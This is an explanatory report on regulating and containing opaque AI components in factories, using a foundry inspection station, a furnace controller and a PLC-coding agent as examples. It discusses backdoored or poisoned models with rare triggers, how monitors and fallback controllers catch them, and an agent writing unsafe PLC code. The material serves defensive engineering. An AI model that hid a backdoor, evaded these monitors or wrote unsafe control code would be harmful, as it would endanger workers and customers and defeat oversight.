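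In manufacturing, NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large makers of medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, vehicles and other transport equipment. It does not list basic metals, so many foundries are not covered, although the company that built the inspection station may be. A car maker that buys the castings is also covered and has to consider the security of its direct suppliers. The foundry may therefore first encounter NIS2 requirements in a customer's contract.

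| Rule | Who must do or disclose what | From | Inspection station | Learned robot stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer support staff literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 | Yes | No, read literally |
| AI Act, Articles 10 to 15 | Provider documents data for authorities and instructs buyers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
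| AI Act, Article 53 | Model maker informs authorities, product builders and the public | 2 August 2025 | No | Only if built on a general-purpose model |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer instructs buyers and documents safety for authorities | 20 January 2027 | Yes, for dangers from the machine | Yes, with a notified body if self-evolving |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer reports exploited weaknesses to authorities and users | 11 September 2026; other duties 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes, if it connects to a device or network |
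| NIS2 | Covered companies report incidents to authorities | National laws, due 17 October 2024 | Depends on the plant | Depends on the plant |

### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data for industrial equipment. Workplace safety law places the main duty on employers, who must guard dangerous machines whatever controls them. The guidance from CISA and its co-authors is voluntary. California requires developers of generative AI offered to the public there to publish a summary of their training data. This can inform a plant about a language-model assistant but not about a camera station. An American foundry therefore depends even more on its contract.

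South Korea's AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's approach. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, drinking water, medical devices and hiring. Providers in those fields must plan how they will explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data, as far as technically feasible. The list does not include general manufacturing, so the rules very likely do not cover an inspection station in a Korean foundry either.

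### What the standards cover

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A company that follows a European harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The harmonised standards for the AI Act were still missing in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the postponement gives the European standards committee time to publish them. Once they exist, machine builders may also use them to show compliance with the new machinery requirements, until machinery law has its own standards.

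In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, on the state of science and technology.

The IEC 62443 series divides security work in a plant among three roles. The plant operator, called the "asset owner" in the series, runs a security programme under part 2-1. Integrators and maintenance companies follow part 2-4 when they install and service systems. Suppliers develop their products under part 4-1, and part 4-2 sets technical requirements for components, such as user authentication and software integrity. Part 3-2 covers the risk assessment and the division of the plant into zones. A company that both builds and installs the station has the tasks of a supplier and an integrator.

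This division works reasonably well for the station as a computer. The supplier has to protect its development process and the integrity of updates, and a weight file can be protected like any other software file. But the series has no specific requirements for training data origin, image labelling, drift or backdoor testing. A supplier could follow part 4-1 carefully and still deliver a validly signed network that someone had already poisoned.

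The main reference for learned safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that offers guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by its use, from making safety decisions automatically to having no influence on safety, and by how far existing methods can assure it. A small decision tree may fit existing safety standards, but a deep network usually needs additional methods. For some technology, no adequate methods are known. The robot's person detector would be in the most demanding category of use, and the station would be in or near the least demanding.

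ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Buyers who want to cite it in a contract should check which parts have been published and name the edition. Once finished, the specification could give assessors an agreed list of evidence to ask for, though it would not make a network interpretable.

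ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223 and has since issued a European Standard on the subject, EN 304 223. The requirements cover a system from design to disposal. Among other things, developers must document their data and models and release hashes of model components they pass on, which would give the foundry's security engineer one of the entries she needs. CISA and its co-authors also recommend two ETSI reports, a guide to the baseline and one on the security of the data supply chain.

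In December 2025, CISA and its co-authors judged that international AI standards were broadly aimed at IT environments. They added that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that untraceable decisions complicate audits. The judgement still seems fair. The ETSI baseline helps secure a model's files and data, but a foundry also needs to know what happens to the production line when the model is wrong, and the standards that deal with this are the least mature.

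### Double regulation or too little regulation?

Disagreement over how to regulate industrial AI nearly prevented the Omnibus. Caroli reports that the European Parliament wanted to remove all regulated products from the AI Act's direct reach, because their makers already had to comply with extensive product laws and a second set of rules would add cost with little benefit. In the end, the Omnibus removed only machinery. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

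Industry's case is easy to understand from a robot maker's position. The robot maker already assesses risks, writes technical documentation, keeps logs and may have to pay a notified body. Under the original act, it would have had to meet a second set of requirements on most of these subjects, with standards that did not exist. The Omnibus refers to a heavier compliance burden than expected, based on experience and consultations with those affected, not on published cost measurements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform's changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time.

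Supporters of stricter duties can point to the Omnibus's own recitals, which describe the AI Act as complementing product law. The Act addresses unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks and a lack of transparency, and it already allowed companies to combine the paperwork for both laws. The Machinery Regulation supports this description, because its detailed requirements for learning systems do not mention whether training data are representative or correctly labelled. Because of the postponement, a robot maker can sell a person detector based on machine learning in 2027 without meeting any legal requirement specific to its training data, and the equivalent rules will come a year later than the original act intended.

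The industry has a strong argument against duplicate assessments, and having one body check a single file would not reduce worker protection. But that argument gives little reason to oppose the content of Article 10, which machinery law did not duplicate. Much now depends on how fully the Commission carries that content over and whether it also gives robot makers a right to information from their suppliers.

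Neither side's position would help much at the inspection station. Requiring full high-risk documentation for every camera that sorts castings would be excessive and could price small suppliers out of the market. A narrower duty, which would cost far less, could require suppliers of any AI component that acts directly on production to disclose its tested operating envelope, error rates and known failure states, which a competent supplier already has on file. The best objection is that businesses can agree on this disclosure by contract, but only buyers with enough bargaining power can secure it that way.

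## Protection concepts for a component that cannot be fully understood

A foundry that can get neither a legal right to information nor a strong contract still has to decide how to run its inspection station, and it can plan around the missing information. A protection concept is the plant operator's documented set of measures to keep a component's faults or compromise from causing harm. For an opaque component, the operator assumes that any output may be wrong and that an attacker may have chosen it, and designs the measures to keep the plant safe even then. Engineers can do this without being able to explain the network, as long as they know everything it can reach.

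### Whether to use AI, and the worst it can do

CISA and its co-authors advise plants to check first whether an established technology would do the job, and whether they can maintain an AI system and the extra equipment it needs. A foundry that casts door handles might manage with a conventional camera program that rejects any casting with a dark spot above a certain size, a rule an engineer can read and change. The program will probably fail on hairline cracks in a rough surface, and the foundry then has to choose between the AI inspection station and about 14 hours of hand inspection per shift.

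If it chooses the station, its engineers list the worst things the station could do, without asking how likely they are.

| Worst behaviour | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Passes every casting | About 50 defective castings per shift go to customers |
| Passes only defects that an attacker has chosen | The same harm on a smaller scale, with normal-looking counts |
| Rejects every casting | The bin overflows and production stops |
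| Switches the signal rapidly on and off | The gate jams or wears out |
| Sends no signal | As delivered, castings pass uninspected |
| Contacts other machines | An intruder uses the station's computer to enter the plant |

The list is short because the station controls a single on/off signal. The last entry is unrelated to inspection, but it could cause the most damage, so the foundry deals with it first.

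### Zones, conduits and one-way data

The IEC 62443 standards define a zone as a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit as a controlled connection between zones. The most detailed recent advice on building them is CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Under zero trust, no person or device gets access merely because it is inside the network, and defenders assume that an intruder is already there. The guide is written for US government bodies, but any organisation can use it. Its premise suits a component that may have arrived compromised, although the guide is not about AI.

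CISA and its partners consider segmentation, the division of a network into zones, one of the most effective controls in OT. Boundaries should follow the plant's functions, and each zone should be able to keep working on its own. They also recommend separating safety systems from control systems. Segmentation can fail when people connect networks that were meant to be separate or misconfigure a switch, so the foundry should test that the station's computer can't reach the historian.

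The station's zone contains the camera, lamp and computer, and needs three conduits:

- **Reject signal.** A single wire runs to an input on the PLC. It can carry "on" or "off" but cannot change the PLC's program. A network cable could, because most OT networks work without authentication.
- **Reports.** The station pushes its counts, scores and logs to a server in a buffer network between the plant and the office. A data diode can enforce the direction in hardware, for example with a light transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other.
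- **Maintenance.** The supplier connects through a jump host, a specially secured computer that is the only entry point for remote access. The foundry opens the connection for an agreed period, requires a second login factor and records the session.

CISA's joint publication calls for the same arrangement for AI that runs outside the plant. The plant sends out the data the system needs without giving it standing access to OT. However, a data diode gives the sender no confirmation that the data arrived, and the supplier cannot carry out remote maintenance through it.

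### A checked way back into the plant

Exporting data is enough for a component that only gives advice. If its advice is to trigger changes automatically, the plant also needs a return path, which the process industry has designed. NAMUR, an association of automation users, developed the NAMUR Open Architecture to carry production data over a second channel without affecting the existing automation, so it suits old plants. According to PROCESS Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, a security gateway on this outward path is meant to let data out without compromising the security of the core process control.

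Requests come back through a separate procedure called Verification of Request, which NAMUR set out in its recommendation NE 178. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype for a water tank while NE 178 was still a draft. In their example, an outside application asks to stop the water supply. The request passes through these steps:

1. A first server checks who is asking and whether that sender may make requests at all.
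2. It compares the request with rules written by the plant operator. In the prototype, the sender may ask only to open or close the inlet valve.
3. It translates the request into the plant's own terms, here "close valve 0041", and a second server finds the matching variable in the control system.
4. The second server checks whether the plant is ready, for instance whether the people needed for the operation are present.
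5. It checks whether the change makes sense at this moment. The water level must be above the midpoint between its upper and lower thresholds.
6. It carries out the change, and both servers store time-stamped records of the request and the replies.

If the thresholds were 20 and 100 litres, the midpoint would be 60, and the system would reject any request to close the inlet at 55 litres, regardless of its stated urgency. If a request needs several changes and one of them is impossible, the whole request fails.

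The plant can apply these checks without knowing anything about the software that sent the request. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the replies reveal no internal details of the plant, so an attacker learns little by sending trial requests. However, according to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for plants to automate the acceptance step, so the procedure does not rely on a person reading each request. The protection therefore depends on how good the operator's rules are, and an unwise request that satisfies all of them will go through.

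### Fixed limits and fallback

Any limit on an AI component has to be stored on a separate device, because an intruder who can replace the component's weights can probably also change a limit stored on the same computer. In the foundry, the limits belong in the PLC, whose program an engineer can read.

The most useful change takes a few lines of code. As delivered, the station switches its signal on to reject a casting, so if the computer fails, the PLC treats every casting as good. The foundry can ask the integrator to reverse this, so that the station sends a short pulse for each good casting and the PLC diverts every casting for which no fresh pulse arrives. If the software crashes or someone cuts the wire, castings then go to the bin instead of to customers. The PLC also limits how often the gate can move and stops the conveyor after ten rejects in a row, which would almost never happen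 by chance when one casting in 40 is a reject.

The guard that protects people's fingers from the gate must work independently of the station, on its own circuit. CISA's joint guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible falsehoods. It also warns more generally that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and recommends that plants set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control.

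The fallback for castings is hand inspection, but two inspectors are rarely free at 2 a.m., so the foundry needs space to store uninspected castings until morning. Without that space, the night shift has a strong reason to bypass the station and keep shipping.

### A simple controller that supervises a complex one

Limits work best when something reliable can take over at once. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea as the Simplex architecture and calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008) illustrates it with a fast but untested program that sorts a list of 1,000 numbers. Before anyone uses the result, a short, proven program checks the order with 999 comparisons and also confirms that no number has gone missing. If the result is wrong or late, BubbleSort, a slow method with a proof of correctness, sorts the original list in at most 499,500 comparisons.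 The final list is therefore always correct, whoever wrote the fast program.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a four-part protection system for machines: a complex controller, a monitor that watches for imminent safety violations, a simple safety controller, and logic that selects which controller is in charge. The safety controller does not have to perform as well as the complex one. In a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, it is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor classifies the situation as safe.

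Suppose the foundry buys an AI component that adjusts the temperature of its melting furnace, and the melt must never exceed 780 °C. A monitor that waits for 780 °C acts too late. If the furnace heats by at most r degrees per minute, the PLC checks every Δt minutes, and stored heat adds up to h degrees after the heater switches off, the PLC has to take over at

T = 780 − r · Δt − h

At 6 degrees per minute, the temperature can rise by 1 degree between checks ten seconds apart. Subtracting this and the 9 degrees of stored heat from 780 °C gives 770 °C. The calculation uses only the furnace's physics, so it holds for any model, including one that an attacker controls. A separate temperature sensor and relay should cut the power if the PLC also fails.

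The AI component can never use the range between 770 and 780 °C, even when that would be safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this limitation for mobile robots. The complex controller can operate freely only within the region from which the simple one can provably recover, and the paper enlarges this region by choosing among several simple controllers.

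*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof for the backup controller with checks during operation that require no knowledge of how either controller works internally. In one of its two case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. In the traditional design, the backup stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses how control can be returned. For the furnace, a cautious rule would be to return control to the AI component only after an engineer has found out why the backup took over.

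All these designs depend on correct measurements. If an intruder changes the reading for a melt at 775 °C to 740 °C, the monitor does not switch. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that research on the architecture has hardly dealt with this case. The furnace's monitor therefore needs its own sensor, wired directly to it.

Simplex fits the inspection station less well because nobody has a short, proven program that checks whether a casting is cracked, as there is for checking whether a list is in order or a furnace is too hot. A second copy of the station would not help much, because both copies would make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes this weakness of duplicated learned components and points to different algorithms or sensors as the remedy. For example, the foundry could tap each casting and compare its ring with that of an uncracked one, since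 larger cracks often change the tone.

### Retraining with a fallback in place

A furnace component also has to keep working as the plant changes. Gu and colleagues describe in a September 2026 paper how Liveline retrains its models for polymer lines while a conventional controller remains on standby. The system has run in several car-parts plants since 2023.

The standby controller is of the PID type, which most factories already use. From the error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value, it calculates a correction:

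u = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of e over time) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

An engineer can read, test and change the fallback controller's three constants. The controller runs all the time and takes over if the learned model is unavailable, outputs a setting outside the permitted range, or is overridden by a worker.

Each retraining cycle has seven stages. The software exports and checks sensor data, trains several versions of a process simulation, and tests them on production runs excluded from training. It then trains several control models in the best simulation, tests them, and installs the best one if it outperforms the current model and meets fixed minimum standards. In the last stage, a weekly check for drift, equipment changes and new data determines whether another cycle starts. If the simulation fails its test twice, or no control model passes, PID control takes over.

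The score for a control model is

S = 0.3 · R + 0.2 · C − 0.5 · D

where R is the reward it earned in the simulation, C is the stability of the process and D is how far its settings depart from those the workers actually used. Half the weight therefore goes to staying close to established practice. When Liveline switched off this last term at one plant for six months, workers overrode 23% of the models even though these had passed every technical test. The trial covered only 15 models, so the figure stands for three or four of them.

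The paper measures stability with an index called Cpk, the distance from the average to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations.

| Control | Average Cpk | Gain over no control |
|---|---|---|
| None (simulated) | 2.63 | – |
| Tuned PID | 3.05 | 16% |
| Learned model | 3.37–3.81 | 28–45% |

The learned models did best, but tuned PID alone achieved between a third and just over half of their improvement. This supports the advice to consider established technology first. A Cpk of 2.63 is already very good, since car makers commonly ask for 1.33 or 1.67. The extra stability matters mainly where it allows tighter tolerances or saves material.

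Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents caused by the learned models, though this too is the company's own unaudited figure. The fallback took over when models were being exchanged and in an early installation where the learned settings exceeded what workers were comfortable with. Production continued each time, which is evidence that the arrangement works under ordinary faults.

This example is weaker evidence about attacks. New models go into production without human approval, and the software takes its training and test data from the same plant systems. An intruder who falsified those data could corrupt both a model and the test that should reject it. Approving each new model by hand would be hard with more than 200 pairs of models, but a foundry that receives three updates a year should be able to do it.

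### Acceptance tests and updates

The foundry can't build a second casting line for the pre-production trials that CISA and its co-authors want, but it can run the station for a few weeks with the reject wire disconnected. The station records its decisions while inspectors continue to sort by hand, so its mistakes have no consequences. This trial also provides the defective castings for the later tests.

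The tests should cover equipment failures as well as castings. A technician covers the lens, dims the lamp, unplugs the network cable and switches off the computer, and notes what the gate does each time. The quality engineer tests each alloy separately. The PLC can then use the alloy code from the production system to send castings of any untested alloy to hand inspection, which enforces an operating envelope even if the supplier never stated one.

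Before anyone loads a model file in production, the security engineer opens it on an isolated computer, in case it carries malicious code. She calculates its hash and stores a copy offline. If the supplier has published no hash, she cannot use her own to confirm that the file was clean on arrival, but she can use it to detect any later change. CISA and its partners recommend regularly testing whether backups can be restored. Where no test system exists, they recommend comparing hashes or comparing the backup with the running program.

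Every update then goes through a formal change procedure. The zero trust guide calls for engineering, safety, operation and maintenance reviews, followed by management approval and a full backup immediately before and after the change. For a model update, the engineering review needs a special test because nobody can tell from two weight files how the versions differ. The foundry can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 images from a recent shift and have an inspector check only the castings on which they disagree. At five seconds each, 120 such castings would take ten minutes. The comparison shows whether the new version is better or worse, but it does not reveal defects that both versions miss.

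### Monitoring, logs and incident response

The zero trust guide from CISA and its partners describes two ways to detect abnormal behaviour. Specification-based detection compares a device's behaviour with a list of what it is allowed to do. For the station, the list would include one decision per casting, an unchanged threshold and weight file, and no connections except the three conduits. Baseline-based detection learns what is normal from past data and raises an alarm when behaviour differs. It can detect problems that nobody listed, but it needs a learning period that covers all normal modes of operation and is free of intruders.

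Drift monitoring belongs to the second type. Liveline's software uses a measure called the population stability index, among others. It sorts values into ranges and compares the share in each range now (a) with the share in a reference period (b):

PSI = Σ (a − b) · ln(a / b)

Suppose 90% of castings used to get a low defect score, 7.5% a medium one and 2.5% a score high enough for rejection. Now the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. The population stability index is 0.012 + 0.052 + 0.017, or about 0.08. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, yet rejects have doubled from 250 to 500 per shift. The foundry should therefore set alarm limits for its own process and keep tracking simple counts such as rejects per shift.

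None of these measures shows whether the decisions are correct, so somebody has to look at castings. If an inspector checks 200 randomly chosen passed castings per shift, which takes about 17 minutes, and the station has stopped detecting anything, the chance of finding at least one defect is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over three shifts the chance rises to 95%. The test with ten known defective castings at the start of each shift is faster, but it covers only the types of defect in those castings, while the random sample can reveal new ones.

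The station should immediately send its logs, including the model version behind each decision, to a system outside its zone, because an intruder who controls the station's computer can otherwise delete them.

The response plan needs names as well as steps. CISA and its partners want plants to decide beforehand where to disconnect systems and who may order it. They recommend reviewing the plan at least quarterly and testing it at least once a year. For the station, it could read:

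1. The shift worker switches the line to hand inspection or storage and sets aside all castings made since the last successful check.
2. The security engineer disconnects the station's conduits, leaves the computer running if possible and saves its logs and weight file.
3. The quality engineer inspects a sample of the castings and decides which customers to warn.
4. A technician restores the last approved version, including software, weights, threshold and lamp settings, on a clean computer.
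5. The quality engineer repeats the acceptance test before the station controls the gate again.

The fifth step is necessary because an approved version may no longer suit the current sand or alloy. If the first delivery contained a backdoor, every stored copy contains it too.

### The station when the supplier discloses nothing

If the supplier answers none of the foundry's questions, the foundry can replace some of the missing answers with its own measurements and reduce how much it relies on the others.

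| Not disclosed | What the foundry does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Alloys and lamps in the training images | Tests its own alloys; sends untested ones to hand inspection | Rare defects in a tested alloy |
| Error rates | Tests 200 defective castings found by hand; repeats a short test every shift | Defect types missing from both tests |
| Behaviour during a failure | Requires a fresh pulse for every good casting | More stoppages |
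| Origin of the network | Opens the file in isolation and approves every change | A backdoor present from the start |
| Outside connections | Allows three conduits only | Functions that need the internet may stop |
| Use of the foundry's images | Blocks the upload | Images the supplier already has |

As an organisational safeguard, the foundry ships a shift's castings only after the station passes the test at the start of the next shift. If somebody replaces the weight file at midnight and the station starts to miss half the defects, the 6 a.m. test will very probably reveal the problem while the bad castings are still in the building. The rule requires storage for about 10,000 castings and delays each delivery by a shift.

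This is probably enough for door handles, but for brake parts the foundry should add a second test based on a different physical principle, such as a tone test. Suppose the station misses 2% of the 50 defects per shift, which is one casting, and the tone test misses 10%. If the two tests fail independently, one defective casting gets through every ten shifts. But a crack too short for the camera may also be too short to change the tone. If the tone test misses half of the defects the camera overlooks, one gets through every two shifts.

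A backdoor with a rare trigger could go undetected despite all these measures, since even the random sample would have to include the one marked casting to reveal it. Only the second test, which does not use the camera, has a good chance of detecting it.

### A language-model agent that can change PLC code

The station controls one signal, and the furnace component controls one temperature. If a maintenance team installed a language-model agent that reads fault reports and rewrites PLC programs, the agent could make the equipment do anything the PLC can control. It could, for example, write a program that ignores the light barrier at the gate. No short list could cover all its bad outputs.

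| | Inspection station | Furnace component | Agent for PLC code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One signal per casting | A temperature setting | A program |
| Limit outside the component | Pulse for each good casting; shipping only after the next test | Temperature range, separate cut-out | No write access to the PLC |
| Fallback | Hand inspection | PID control | Last approved program |
| Human approval | Every model update | Every model update | Every program change |

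The right pattern is what Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, which restricts a system's authority, its connections and the damage it can do. An AI agent that edits a PLC program, for example, works on a copy on a computer with no network route to the PLC. After the agent proposes a change, a simulated controller runs the new version, and an engineer compares it line by line with the old one. She then loads it onto the PLC herself, using her own login and a second factor. Safety functions run on a separate controller that the agent cannot read or change.

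*GURU* (2026) proposes a more automated version for engineering work in critical fields, with a rules engine between learned agents and validated calculation software. This may suit checks that can be written as rules, such as "no output may switch on while the guard is open". The rules engine cannot check whether a new program does what the maintenance team wanted.

In one respect, the agent is easier to control than the station, because an engineer can read the ladder logic it writes and notice, for example, a missing light barrier. But if she can review 200 lines an hour and the agent produces 2,000 in a few minutes, she needs ten hours to catch up. The plant should therefore limit the size and number of changes the agent may propose. Results from agents that change code on production PLCs are hard to find, so a plant that tries this has little experience to draw on.

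### What containment cannot do

A wrong temperature can lie well within the furnace limits. If the share of porous castings rises by 0.02 percentage points per degree, as in the earlier formula, a setting of 750 °C instead of 700 °C produces 100 more porous castings in every 10,000. The monitor would not react, because 750 °C is safe for the furnace. The foundry could narrow the range to 715–725 °C, but this would leave the AI component almost nothing to optimise. Limiting how fast the setting may change gives staff more time, and regular porosity measurements can reveal the damage afterwards.

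Fixed limits can stop the station from damaging the gate or attacking the PLC, but they cannot make its inspections accurate, because both of its possible outputs are always within the permitted range. How much a plant needs to know about a component therefore depends on what the plant relies on it to do. The plant can protect its workers from the station without understanding the network, but to protect its customers it needs evidence about the castings, either from the supplier or from its own inspections.

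Human approval has limits too. Nobody can confirm a decision every three seconds, and even when there is more time, approval easily becomes a habit. An engineer who signs off 40 agent changes a week, one in 500 of them harmful, would see a harmful one about every three months, and people are poor at watching for events that rare. Approval works better when it is reserved for a few important decisions, such as model updates, and when the approver sees evidence that does not come from the component itself.

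The last limit is staff time. The short test and the random sample take roughly an hour a day across three shifts, not counting log review. In a small foundry, one person may handle quality, security and purchasing. CISA and its partners acknowledge that tools for tracking every device in a plant can cost too much. An outside service can monitor the network instead, but it needs its own connection, which the foundry then has to control.

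A small firm can start with the measures that an electrician and a PLC programmer can set up without a data scientist. These are a wire for the reject signal, a pulse for each good casting, a remote connection that stays closed between visits, and a box of ten defective castings. The rule on delayed shipping requires only floor space. If the foundry can't spare the hour a day for checks, it can't safely run the station on parts that matter and should keep inspecting those by hand.
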